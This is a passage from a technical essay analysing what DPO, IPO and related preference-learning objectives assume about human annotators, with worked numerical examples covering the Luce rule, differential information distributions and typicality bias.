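Rearranging shows that r − log p* has the same value at y₁ and y₂. If comparisons link all the responses, directly or through a chain, it has the same value everywhere, so exp(r) is proportional to p*. In the running example, the annotator chooses C over A with odds of 5 to 2 and B over A with odds of 3 to 2. The strengths of A, B and C are therefore in the ratio 2 : 3 : 5, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives p* = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

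Dumoulin and colleagues checked this on a simulated annotator who judges numbers between −10 and 10. They gave p* a tall, narrow peak at −2.5 and a lower, broader one at 2.5, drew 32,768 pairs evenly from the range, and trained a small network on the simulated choices. After rescaling, the exponential of the learned reward closely followed both peaks.

A developer could skip the reward model and use log π as the reward. Because the probabilities in π must sum to 1, the minimum is then π = p*. In the running example, the resulting policy answers C half the time, and the reference model does not influence it. Inclusive Learning From Human Feedback (Xu et al., 2023) works this way.

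### A family of preference processes

Dumoulin and colleagues doubt that annotators follow the Luce rule exactly, and they extend the result to a family of processes. Each process assigns a response the score

Ω(y) = f(y) log p*(y) + g(y), with f(y) > 0,

and the annotator picks y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(Ω(y₁) − Ω(y₂)). The function f sets how strongly differences in log p* affect the choice, and g (unrelated to the g in the giraffe task) adds a bonus or penalty that does not depend on p*. The Luce rule has f = 1 and g = 0.

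Suppose that the training loss uses the same f and g as the annotator, with π in place of p*. By the argument above, the two scores can differ only by a constant C at the minimum:

f(y) log π(y) + g(y) = f(y) log p*(y) + g(y) + C.

The g terms cancel, leaving π(y) = p*(y) exp(C/f(y)). Since f is positive, a positive C would make every response more probable under π than under p*, and a negative C would make every response less probable. Neither is possible because both distributions sum to 1, so C is zero and π = p*.

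DPO belongs to this family. It scores a response as β log π − β log π_ref, so f = β and g = −β log π_ref. By the theorem, DPO therefore recovers p* when annotators use the same β and π_ref in their judgements.

### Two readings of DPO

Suppose first that annotators follow the Luce rule and the developer trains with DPO. To match the choices, β log(π/π_ref) must equal log p* up to a constant, so

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p*(y)^(1/β).

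This is the posterior over responses with log p* as the reward. Dumoulin and colleagues call it a product of experts, because a response can be probable only if it has support from both distributions. In the running example at β = 1, the policy is (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) although p* is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and no other value of β would make the policy equal to p*.

Annotators might instead judge improvement over the reference model, preferring the response whose probability p* raises more relative to that model. DPO assumes a process of the same form, so the trained policy is p*. Dumoulin and colleagues think this could happen if annotators take basic fluency for granted and their choices express only corrections to the text.

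An annotator of this kind whose p* is (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) over responses A, B and C would want A most often. Dividing p* by the reference model's probabilities gives ratios of 0.77 for A, 1.15 for B and 1.92 for C. (Rescaled to sum to 1, these ratios form what later work calls the differential information distribution.) At β = 1, C beats A with probability 1.92/(1.92 + 0.77), or 0.71, because the reference model produces C less often than this annotator wants. C beats B with probability 0.625, and B beats A with probability 0.6. The Luce annotator whose favourite is C chooses with the same probabilities, so DPO trains the same policy on both annotators' choices.

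Other processes fit the same choices too:

| Assumed process | p*(A) | p*(B) | p*(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce rule | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Luce rule with γ = 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Improvement over the reference, β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Improvement over the reference, β = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Improvement over the reference, β = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

The table could go on indefinitely. For any p* that gives all three responses positive probability, one can set f = 1 and choose g to make up the difference between log p* and the logarithms of the strengths. More data would not rule out any row, since every row reproduces the choice probabilities exactly.

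Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, describe the DPO optimum without mentioning p* or a reward. For any two responses,

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × (odds that y₁ beats y₂)^(1/β).

For C and A at β = 1, this again gives odds of 5 to 12. The ratios for all pairs determine the whole policy. Kim and colleagues build a family of losses that match these ratios, including DPO, and prove that all of them have the same optimum if the policy can represent it. The losses weight pairs differently, so real training runs can still produce different policies. On a dialogue task, some losses in the family beat DPO on both the quality and the diversity of responses. If the odds are inconsistent, as with cyclic preferences, no policy can match all the ratios, and different losses may lead to different compromises.

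The formula uses only the reference model and the choice odds, so it holds under either reading. But the improvement reading has an awkward requirement, because the annotator's β must equal the developer's. If annotators use β₁ and the developer trains with β₂, the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) (p*(y)/π_ref(y))^(β₁/β₂).

With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.1, the policy answers C 98% of the time, although p* gives C a probability of only 19%. Developers choose β based on how the trained model behaves, so it would match the annotators' sensitivity only by coincidence.

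Dumoulin and colleagues simulated both kinds of annotator with the two-peaked p*. With annotators who judged improvement, DPO recovered p*. With Luce annotators, they started from a broad bell curve centred on zero, and the trained policy closely matched the predicted product at β = 1, 4 and 16. According to the formula, the policy's density at the right-hand peak should be about 20 times its density at zero when β = 1, 1.9 times when β = 4 and 1.07 times when β = 16, so at the highest setting the annotator's peaks have almost no effect on the policy. These experiments confirm the algebra, but the researchers knew which process applied because they had programmed the annotators.

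### Evidence about the process

The two readings predict different choices if the reference model changes. Suppose a new reference model gives all three responses equal probability. The Luce annotator would still pick C over A 71% of the time, but the annotator who judges improvement at β = 1 would now pick A over C 71% of the time, because the reference model no longer gives C less probability than it should have.

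Real annotators have no access to π_ref, but the giraffe task shows how they could act as if they did. Sanborn and Griffiths drop g from their formula by assuming that it is about equal for both objects. If g is instead the reference model, and p is p*, the formula becomes the DPO process at β = 1. An annotator would follow this process if told that one answer came from an ideal assistant and the other from the current model, and asked which was the ideal assistant's. Answer A would be a poor guess despite being common under p*, because it is even more common under the reference model. But annotators are usually asked which answer is better, which gives them no reason to discount an answer because the current model often produces it.

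The available evidence suggests that annotators do not discount in this way. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of language models as judges of writing, cites 2025 work that found a preference for familiar text, known as typicality bias, in human preference data. Familiar text is not necessarily probable under a particular reference model, and it may also be better. But if annotators do reward text that is probable under the reference model, g has the opposite sign from the one DPO assumes.

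The reference model would then count more than once. Let q be the annotator's judgement of quality alone, and suppose that the strengths are proportional to q π_ref^α for some positive α. DPO converges to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) q(y)^(1/β).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the reference model's probabilities are raised to the sixth power. Developers usually lower β to reduce the reference model's influence, but here a lower β also amplifies the annotators' preference for familiar text.

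How annotators choose may not be a fixed trait. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare short stretches of driving in a simple game with coins, obstacles and a goal (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025). Someone might prefer the stretch that collected more points, or the one that involved better decisions given where the vehicle started. Showing people the relevant totals, or training them to use one criterion, brought their choices close to the intended preference model. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not others. After training, people also had trouble applying a criterion in a new domain, which the researchers attributed to fatigue.

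A developer who wants annotators to judge improvement could therefore try asking them to. The game experiments don't show that this would work for chatbot responses, where "what the model usually writes" is much harder to convey than a score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Knox and colleagues that parallels the ambiguity of DPO. One can derive the standard method for fine-tuning language models from either criterion, because choosing a single response leaves little room for the two to differ.

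### Long and short responses

The Luce rule oddly favors short responses, because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, so long responses almost always have lower probabilities than short ones. A ten-token sentence with an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.2 per token has a probability of about 10^(−7). A forty-token sentence with an average of 0.3 has a probability of about 10^(−21), even though its tokens are more predictable on average. Under the Luce rule, an annotator would choose the short sentence essentially every time.

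An annotator who follows the Luce rule can prefer short text even when p* favours long text. Dumoulin and colleagues trained one model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as the p* of a simulated annotator. Samples from this p* are long, but when the annotator used the Luce rule to compare sentences of at most 20 tokens with sentences of at least 30, it picked the short one about 97% of the time. There are far more possible long sentences than short ones, so each long sentence gets a tiny share of the probability.

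The suggested correction divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, setting f(y) = 1/|y|, where |y| is the length of the response. This compares average token probabilities, so in the example above the long sentence wins with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. With this rule, the annotator modelled on long sentences picked short ones only 5% of the time. The corrected process still belongs to the family, so a policy trained with the same correction recovers p*. SimPO, a later objective, also averages log-probabilities over tokens.

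People do not show the bias towards short text that the uncorrected rule implies. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that people tended to favour longer responses in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons. Dumoulin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues for a slight preference in the same direction.

A p* inferred with the Luce rule may be useless as a policy, even if a defender of the rule is right that p* does not have to resemble a language model and that one can always find strengths that fit the choices. If an annotator is indifferent between all strings of up to 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, the Luce rule makes p* uniform over these strings. More than 99.99% of them are exactly 50 tokens long, and almost all are gibberish. DPO avoids this outcome because an indifferent annotator leaves the policy at the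 reference model.

The example also shows how far real data are from the theorem's conditions. Dumoulin and colleagues used 32,768 comparisons in their sentence experiments, far fewer than the number of possible sentences, yet they still steered the model. They suggest that the reference model may concentrate on the small part of the space that contains sensible text, or that steering a model doesn't require an accurate estimate of p*.

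### The distribution of winners

Developers often train models to imitate the chosen responses, but these are distributed differently from p*. Suppose both members of each pair are drawn independently and uniformly from the three responses in the running example, and the annotator follows the Luce rule. The winners are then A, B and C with probabilities 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41. This distribution is flatter than p* because even a weak response wins when its opponent is also weak. If both responses instead come from the reference model, the probabilities are 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13, so a policy that imitated the winners would answer A more than half the time.

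Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, work out how to get from the winners back to p*. They have in mind an expert with beliefs about continuous quantities, such as which settings of a learning algorithm will work well. When the pairs come evenly from the whole space, the probability that a point appears and wins depends on the point only through its density under p*, and rises with that density. The winners' density therefore increases in the same direction as p*, but less steeply. Mikkola and colleagues express this as

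∇ log p*(y) = τ(y) ∇ log p_w(y),

where p_w is the density of winners, ∇ denotes the direction and rate of steepest increase, and τ is the correction for flattening. Under the Luce rule, τ(y) equals the average probability that y wins, divided by the average of its win probability times its loss probability. If y wins half the time against every opponent, τ is 2. If it wins 99% of the time, τ is 100, because a point that already beats nearly everything can hardly win more often, however much its density under p* increases.

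The correction thus varies from point to point, so no single exponent can turn the winners' density into p*. Mikkola and colleagues estimate the correction with a diffusion model and report recovering complicated densities from hundreds to thousands of comparisons by simulated experts. Exact recovery requires knowing both the form and the amount of noise in the expert's choices. If the amount is unknown, so is the exponent on p*, the same ambiguity Sanborn and Griffiths found.

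Some methods make the winners' distribution the target instead. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) uses "true human preference" to mean the distribution that produced the preferred responses in the dataset. If those responses won comparisons between samples from the reference model, the target in the running example is (0.54, 0.33, 0.13). One can estimate this distribution without a theory of how annotators choose, but it depends on which responses the annotators saw. The same annotator would therefore have a different "true preference" if the model that supplied the pairs changed.

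### Whether preferences should be a target

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) makes the strongest case for learning a distribution. It argues that the definition of the alignment problem does not involve rewards, and that the KL-penalised objective behaves strangely as data accumulate. In ordinary statistics, a penalty that pulls an estimate towards a starting point should fade as evidence grows. But in RLHF, if the penalty's weight, β, shrinks to zero, the policy collapses onto the response with the highest reward, and if β stays fixed, the reference model distorts the result however much data there is.

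The paper instead assumes that a target language model π* exists and that annotators choose according to the Luce rule with exponent γ. The simplest of its three objectives replaces the DPO log-ratios with γ log π and puts the reference model in a separate KL penalty, whose weight can approach zero without causing collapse. Without the penalty, the error KL(π*, π) shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that π* is among a finite set of candidate policies and that the compared responses cover those that π* tends to produce.

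The guarantee also depends on γ, which the developer sets. If annotators follow the plain Luce rule and the developer sets γ to 0.5, the policy converges just as reliably to (0.11, 0.24, 0.66) instead of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Dumoulin and colleagues rightly say that their framework makes hidden assumptions explicit. But the link between p* and the ideal model remains an assumption, and they question whether p* would make a good policy.

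One reason for doubt is that p* depends partly on how carefully people choose. Suppose the annotator in the running example keeps the same opinion of the responses but slows down and chooses more consistently, so that the odds of each choice are squared. C now beats A with odds of 25 to 4, and under the Luce reading, p* moves from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.11, 0.24, 0.66). If A is a factual error that the annotator sometimes misses, a policy that reproduces p* will repeat the error in 11% or 20% of its answers, depending on how carefully the annotator chose. Reproducing the distribution makes more sense when the variation reflects real variety in what people want, as with suggestions for a pet's name.

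The Luce rule is also sensitive to how one counts the options. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on predicting human behaviour for robotics, describes the long-standing objection that adding a duplicate of an option distorts the choice probabilities. In *Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (2016), Ragain and Ugander found that a model that doesn't assume Luce's axiom predicted choices better than standard Luce-type models on datasets known to violate the axiom.

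The same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose C has three equally good wordings, each with a strength of 0.5. Comparisons between different answers don't change, but the strengths now add up to 2, and p* gives the three wordings of C a combined probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5. A policy trained to match p* would answer C more often because there are more ways to say it. DPO at β = 1 avoids this problem as long as the reference model divides its original probability of 0.1 among the three wordings. The product of reference probability and strength still adds up to 0.05 for C, and the policy still answers C 19% of the time.

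## Preferences as the difference between two policies

An implicit preference distribution describes what an annotator likes. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) start instead from two policies, the reference model and a target π* that the developer hopes to reach. They ask what evidence would turn the reference model into the target, and show that preference pairs can contain this evidence even if nobody has judged the responses. An October 2025 revision, *Differential Information Distribution*, presents the argument as a Bayesian perspective on DPO.

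### Evidence that turns one policy into another

Let X be an event such as "the response is safe". Won and colleagues place two conditions on it. The probability of X may depend on the response but not on the model that wrote it:

P(X | y, π_ref) = P(X | y).

Conditioning the reference model on X must also produce the new policy π:

π(y) = P(y | π_ref, X).

By Bayes' rule, the two conditions together give

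π(y) = π_ref(y) P(X | y) / P(X | π_ref),

where P(X | π_ref) is the probability that X holds for a response drawn from the reference model. This probability is the same for every y, so π(y)/π_ref(y) is proportional to P(X | y).

Now suppose someone picks a response uniformly from all possible responses and finds that X holds. A uniform prior favours no response, so the posterior probability of y is also proportional to P(X | y), and therefore to the ratio of the two policies:

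P(y | X) = (π(y)/π_ref(y)) / Σ (π(y′)/π_ref(y′)),

with the sum running over all responses y′. Won and colleagues call this the differential information distribution, and they use its entropy to explain how probabilities shift during training.

In the running example, the policy is (0.46, 0.35, 0.19). The distribution for the move from the reference model to this policy is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which matches the annotator's strengths. The optimality event from control as inference is one possible X, since its probabilities for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

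A suitable X exists for any two policies that give every response positive probability. Multiplying every ratio by a positive constant less than 1/r, where r is the largest ratio, gives the probabilities of X. Here r is 1.92, so the constant must be less than about 0.52. X would exist even if the new policy had learned to make arithmetic errors, so its existence doesn't show that an update is an improvement.

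The uniform prior also makes the distribution harder to interpret. Won and colleagues describe the distribution for a safety update as a distribution of safe sentences, but most of its probability would fall on harmless gibberish, as with the indifferent annotator under the Luce rule. DPO uses only the ratio, which does not depend on the uniform prior.

### Labels that identify a source

The main theorem concerns a particular way of making preference pairs. The developer draws the chosen response from π_ref and, independently, the rejected response from another policy, π_l. Imagine that someone shuffles a pair and asks which response came from π_ref. If both answers are equally likely in advance, Bayes' rule gives

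P(y₁ came from π_ref) = π_ref(y₁)π_l(y₂) / (π_ref(y₁)π_l(y₂) + π_ref(y₂)π_l(y₁)).

This is the formula from the giraffe task, with the reference model as the category. Dividing the top and bottom by π_l(y₁)π_l(y₂) turns it into the Bradley-Terry formula with π_ref/π_l as the strength. "Chosen" then means only that the response came from π_ref, and a response tends to be chosen if it is more probable under π_ref than under π_l.

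The theorem also requires the two ratios to match up to a power:

π_ref(y)/π_l(y) ∝ (π*(y)/π_ref(y))^β.

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) ),

which is DPO's own formula with π* in place of the trained policy. With unlimited pairs that cover all the responses, DPO therefore recovers π*.

At β = 1, the policies form an evenly spaced sequence:

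| Policy | A | B | C | Odds of A against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of rejected responses, π_l | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 15 to 1 |
| Source of chosen responses, π_ref | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 6 to 1 |
| Target, π* | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 2.4 to 1 |

Each step divides the odds of A against C by 2.5. The probability of drawing C from π_ref and A from π_l is 0.1 × 0.714 = 0.071, and the probability of the reverse is 0.6 × 0.048 = 0.029. C is therefore the chosen response in 71% of the pairs that contain one A and one C. This is the same rate as for the annotator who likes C best, although no one expressed a preference here.

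A is still the chosen response in 60% of all pairs, because π_ref usually produces it. DPO lowers A's probability anyway, because A makes up 71% of the rejected responses.

The same algebra covers chosen responses from a third source, s. At its optimum, DPO then gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) (s(y)/π_l(y))^(1/β).

In the Olmo 3 pairs, a larger model wrote every chosen response and a smaller one wrote every rejected response. If the two models answered independently, a Bradley-Terry fit would estimate the ratio of their probabilities. That ratio reflects every difference between the models, including those unrelated to quality. Suppose the larger model used bulleted lists in 60% of its answers and the smaller one in 50%, and that list use was unrelated to everything else in the text. The larger model's odds of using a list would be 1.5 times the smaller one's. With β = 0.1, DPO would multiply the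 policy's odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, so a policy that started out using lists in half its answers would end up using them in 98%.

A developer can also draw the chosen responses from a stronger model and the rejected ones from the reference model. At β = 1, the reference model's probabilities then cancel, and DPO reproduces the stronger model's distribution. At smaller values of β, DPO exaggerates the differences between the stronger model and the reference model.

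### Pairs that someone has judged

In the standard procedure, an annotator picks the chosen responses, so their distribution differs from π_ref. Won and colleagues point out that developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, which brings π_ref closer to that distribution.

Treating winners and losers as independent draws from two sources works surprisingly well in the running example. Under the Luce rule, the winners among the original reference model's responses follow the distribution (0.54, 0.33, 0.13), as before, and the losers follow (0.66, 0.27, 0.07). Assuming independence gives odds of 2.45 to 1 that C beats A, close to the true 2.5. If a new reference model imitates the winners, DPO at β = 1 leads to (0.40, 0.36, 0.24), whether the odds are 2.45 or 2.5.

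The approximation requires a noisy annotator. Suppose the annotator always picks C over B and B over A. C then beats A every time, but the source formula, applied to the new winners and losers, gives odds of only about 44 to 1. The formula treats the two responses in a pair as independent, whereas here the winner is always the better of the two.

Some of Won and colleagues' own data have this property. To build the Magpie-G27 dataset, they generated five responses to each prompt with one model, scored them with a reward model, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The higher-scoring response in each pair is always labeled as preferred, so no finite power of the policy ratio matches the labels exactly.

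### Why the reward must be a log-ratio

Won and colleagues also prove that, under the theorem's premises, β log(π/π_ref) is the only reward, up to an additive constant, that leads preference training to π*. With unlimited comparisons linking all the responses, the fitted reward must equal β log(π*/π_ref) up to a constant, so the developer's reward formula must give this value when the policy is π*. Since any policy could be the target, this determines the formula for every policy.

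The reward log π would instead lead to the policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) on the pairs in the running example. This policy matches the labels perfectly, but it is the differential information distribution rather than the target policy.

The uniqueness applies to the reward and not to the loss built from it. Kim and colleagues constructed a whole family of losses that share DPO's optimum. It also depends on the match between the two policy ratios, which is less of a restriction than it looks. For any π_ref, π_l and β, one can define

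π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) (π_ref(y)/π_l(y))^(1/β),

and the match holds automatically. DPO will recover this policy from the pairs, but the theorem gives no reason to want it. At β = 1, it continues the move from π_l to π_ref by the same distance in log-probability. At β = 0.1, the same pairs carry the policy ten times as far, to (0.001, 0.018, 0.982).

Won and colleagues defend the match between ratios by linking it to log-margins. A policy's log-margin on a pair is its log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one. They argue that the match is equivalent to π_ref having a much larger margin than π_l exactly when π* has a much larger margin than π_ref. They also argue that methods such as SimPO implicitly rely on this condition when they widen the margin.

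However, sharing an ordering does not guarantee that a single power relates the two ratios. Suppose π_ref/π_l is in the proportions 1 : 10^3 : 10^9 for A, B and C, while π*/π_ref is in the proportions 1 : 10^6 : 10^9. In both cases, C beats B and B beats A at least 99.9% of the time. But matching the ratios for A and B requires β = 0.5, while matching them for A and C requires β = 1. The proof treats preference probabilities close to 1 as interchangeable, although the odds for 99.9% and 99.9999% differ by a factor of about a thousand.

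### The ideal source of rejected responses

A developer who knows the target can solve the matching condition for π_l:

π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) (π_ref(y)/π*(y))^β.

Won and colleagues prove that, when the chosen responses come from π_ref, only this source of rejected responses leads DPO to π*. For the target (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) at β = 1, the unscaled values are 0.78, 0.26 and 0.052, or (0.71, 0.24, 0.05) after rescaling to sum to 1. The rejected responses should therefore overrepresent responses that the target makes less likely than the reference model does.

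The paper offers the formula as a way to settle a disagreement among researchers. Some look for rejected responses that are much worse than the chosen ones, while others prefer pairs with small differences. Under the formula, the right contrast depends on the target and on β. At β = 0.1, the ideal source for the same target is (0.61, 0.29, 0.09), almost the same as the reference model, and a larger contrast would make DPO overshoot the target.

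A small contrast makes the labels less informative, though. At β = 0.1, C would beat A in only 52% of their comparisons. It would take about 1,900 comparisons for the expected majority to be two standard errors from an even split, compared with about 22 at β = 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it does not account for the need for more comparisons.

The larger difficulty is that the formula contains π*, which the developer doesn't know. Won and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest approximating the target in stages using strong teacher models. But if a teacher were close enough to π* to supply the probabilities, the developer could train on its responses directly. The formula is more useful for diagnosing a dataset whose two sources are known, because it shows which policy DPO will move towards.

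### Testing the reward

Won and colleagues first tested the theory on 32 abstract classes instead of sentences. They gave each class a random logit and used the exponentials of the logits as the reference model's relative probabilities. To obtain the target, they divided the logits by a temperature τ, which flattens the distribution when τ is above 1 and sharpens it when τ is below 1. They then constructed π_l so that the ratios matched exactly at β = 1, and trained on pairs with chosen responses drawn from π_ref and rejected ones from π_l.

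With log π as the reward, the trained policy converged to the differential information distribution, as predicted. The paper also compared DPO with the preference objectives SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and Cal-DPO. ORPO and SimPO use no reference model. Of the several settings tried for each objective, the comparison used the one that came closest to the target at any point in training. DPO was still nearest to the target at every temperature, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence.

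This confirms the algebra, but the researchers had built the data to satisfy DPO's assumptions. If they had generated the labels from the target's own probabilities, the reward log π would have recovered the target and DPO would not have. The choice of target also shows how weak the first condition on X is. At τ = 4, the ratio π*/π_ref is proportional to π_ref^(−3/4), so the "evidence" for a response is its low probability under the reference model. For a single fixed reference model, this still counts as a property of the response.

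The source construction was less reliable with real language models. To estimate the differential information distribution of a trained policy, Won and colleagues generated responses from that policy and from its reference model, labelled the trained policy's responses as chosen, and trained a third model on these pairs with log π as the reward. The third model's log-probabilities should rise with the log-ratio of the other two. They checked this by fitting a line to four sampled responses for each prompt. The slope had the right sign or was zero for 80.4% of prompts in one configuration, but for only 28.1% in another, which is worse than expected by chance. They attribute this to unstable optimisation. They had also generated the training responses by always taking the most probable next token, whereas the theorem requires random draws.

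To find out what existing preference data encode, Won and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open language model, on two instruction-following datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro. They compared DPO's reward, β log(π/π_ref), with β log π, using four values of β between 0.02 and 0.2. A separate 27-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers to 1,000 test prompts. DPO scored higher on both datasets when each method used its best β at each epoch. Won and colleagues conclude that such preferences are better understood as encoding the difference between π_ref and π* than as encoding π* itself. *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, by Yun, Kim and colleagues, instead models preferences as carrying information about the target language model.

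We can't decide between these views by comparing reward-model scores. The Luce annotator and the annotator who judges improvement over the reference model make the same choices in the running example, so reward models trained on their choices would give the same scores. If those scores are the logarithms of the strengths, then at β = 1 the policy trained without the reference model, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), averages −1.03 and the DPO policy, (0.46, 0.35, 0.19), averages −1.29. The reference-free policy scores higher under either view, even though it is the wrong target for one of the two annotators.

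DPO's higher score on the real data may have a simpler explanation. The reference model keeps the policy close to fluent text, and a reward model will probably score fluent text higher whatever criteria the annotators used. Length may also matter. Suppose a chosen response has a log-probability of −300 and a shorter rejected response has one of −100. With the reward β log π and β = 0.1, this pair starts with a loss of about 20, whereas every pair starts at 0.69 under DPO. Much of the reference-free method's early training therefore goes to correcting differences in length, which may have lowered its score.

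The judge is another source of uncertainty. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links biases in reward models to artefacts in their training data and warns that relying on these artefacts can make evaluation unreliable. Retraining reward models on pairs designed to counter these biases reduced their average miscalibration by 6.9%. DPO's higher scores are good evidence that, by this judge's standard, including the reference model helped.

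### When annotators favour typical text

The first condition on X is supposed to keep the evidence separate from the prior. Typicality bias blurs the two, because people prefer familiar text, which a language model also tends to make probable. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) explains the bias using psychological findings that people come to like what they encounter often and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better.

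They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

plus a noise term that is the same for all responses to a prompt and therefore has no effect. Here r_true measures how well the response does its job, and α sets the strength of the bias. As with the Luce annotator who favours familiar text, the posterior over responses then raises π_ref to the power 1 + α/β.

Suppose A, B and C are equally good, so unbiased annotators would leave the policy at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. A's probability rises to 0.98, B's falls to 0.015, and C appears about twice in 100,000 responses. Even a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation would produce this result, so Zhang and colleagues regard the data as a separate cause of lost diversity.

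Typicality bias does not strictly violate the condition that Won and colleagues set, since how familiar a sentence sounds to a reader does not depend on which model wrote it. The update is also correct for the event "the annotator approves". It is incorrect when a developer treats approval as evidence of quality alone, because part of the approval repeats information already in the prior.

A developer who knew α could correct the bias by changing the reward in the DPO loss to β log π − (β − α) log π_ref. The optimum would be π_ref exp(r_true/β), with the prior counted once. If α equalled β, the loss would not need the reference model, because the annotators' choices would already contain the prior. Training with β log π would produce the posterior that DPO is meant to reach. This is a further reason not to infer the meaning of preference data by comparing the two rewards.

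To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated individual responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical response received the higher helpfulness rating. They measured typicality with two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, which have not undergone preference training. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM. The similarity of these estimates, from models by different developers, suggests that the raters favoured text that is typical in general, rather than typical of only one model.

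These values need to be rescaled before they go into the exponent, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For responses of 200 tokens, an effect of 0.57 per unit of average log-probability equals 0.57/200, or about 0.003, per unit of total log-probability. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.03, whereas inserting 0.57 directly would give 6.7. In the example with three equally good responses, an exponent of 1.03 would raise A's probability from 0.60 to 0.61. The measurement is evidence of a bias, but it does not show that the bias is strong enough to cause the collapse the formula allows.

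Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more typical and more helpful than a confusing one with the same facts. Some of the estimated α may therefore reflect the raters' good judgement, and removing all of it would discard that judgement too.

Other researchers have proposed different causes for the loss of diversity. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists both typicality bias and sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on outputs the model already favours. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) cites reward-model overfitting and an overly concentrated reference model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserves diversity and DPO reduces it. This fits typicality bias, but a small β can also concentrate the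 policy during DPO, even if the annotators are unbiased.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to prompt the unchanged model for several responses and their probabilities, instead of a single response. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompting. The trained models evidently retain much of the variety that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. But the same prompt could recover it whether annotators, a small β or an earlier training stage had caused the loss, so the result doesn't identify the cause.

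## What other objectives assume

DPO uses the reference model as the prior and measures evidence in log-odds. Other objectives replace the prior, the measure of evidence, or the preference pairs. Some still lead to an exact posterior over responses, but for others no likelihood matches the loss.

### IPO and bounded evidence

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, place RLHF and DPO in a family of objectives built directly on choice probabilities. Each member of the family maximises

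Σ π(y) E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − τ KL(π, π_ref),

where the average E runs over opponents y′ from the comparison distribution (the distribution that supplies the pairs), Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and τ does the job of β. If Ψ turns a probability into log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average equals the reward of y minus a constant, and the optimum is the same as DPO's.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) leaves the probability unchanged. The reward is then w(y), the expected win rate of y. The derivation of the posterior over responses works for any reward, so the optimum is

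π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/τ).

Suppose each opponent in the running example is drawn uniformly from the three responses, and a response wins half the time against itself. The win rates of A, B and C are then 0.395, 0.492 and 0.613. At τ = 0.1, the odds of C against A grow by a factor of exp(0.218/0.1), or 8.8, and the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.26, 0.35 and 0.39. DPO at β = 0.1 multiplies the same odds by about 9,500, and its policy produces C 98% of the time.

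Most of this gap comes from the difference in units. Near even odds, raising the log-odds by 1 raises the win probability by about 0.25, so for weak preferences IPO behaves like DPO with β at about 4τ. In the example, DPO at β = 0.42 also gives (0.26, 0.35, 0.39), and IPO at τ = 0.024 puts 98% on C. A developer who moves from DPO to IPO and keeps the same coefficient therefore weakens the evidence about fourfold.

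IPO and DPO differ substantially when preferences are strong. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so IPO can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). DPO uses log-odds, which are unbounded. If a prompt has only two responses and the preference for one rises from 99% to 99.9%, DPO at β = 1 raises that response's odds about tenfold, while IPO at τ = 1 raises them by less than 1%. If annotators always prefer one response, IPO still has a finite optimum, but DPO does not. When the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, IPO gives the preferred one a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.62 at τ = 1.

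Azar and colleagues train IPO by least squares. For each pair, let h be the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is

(h − 1/(2τ))².

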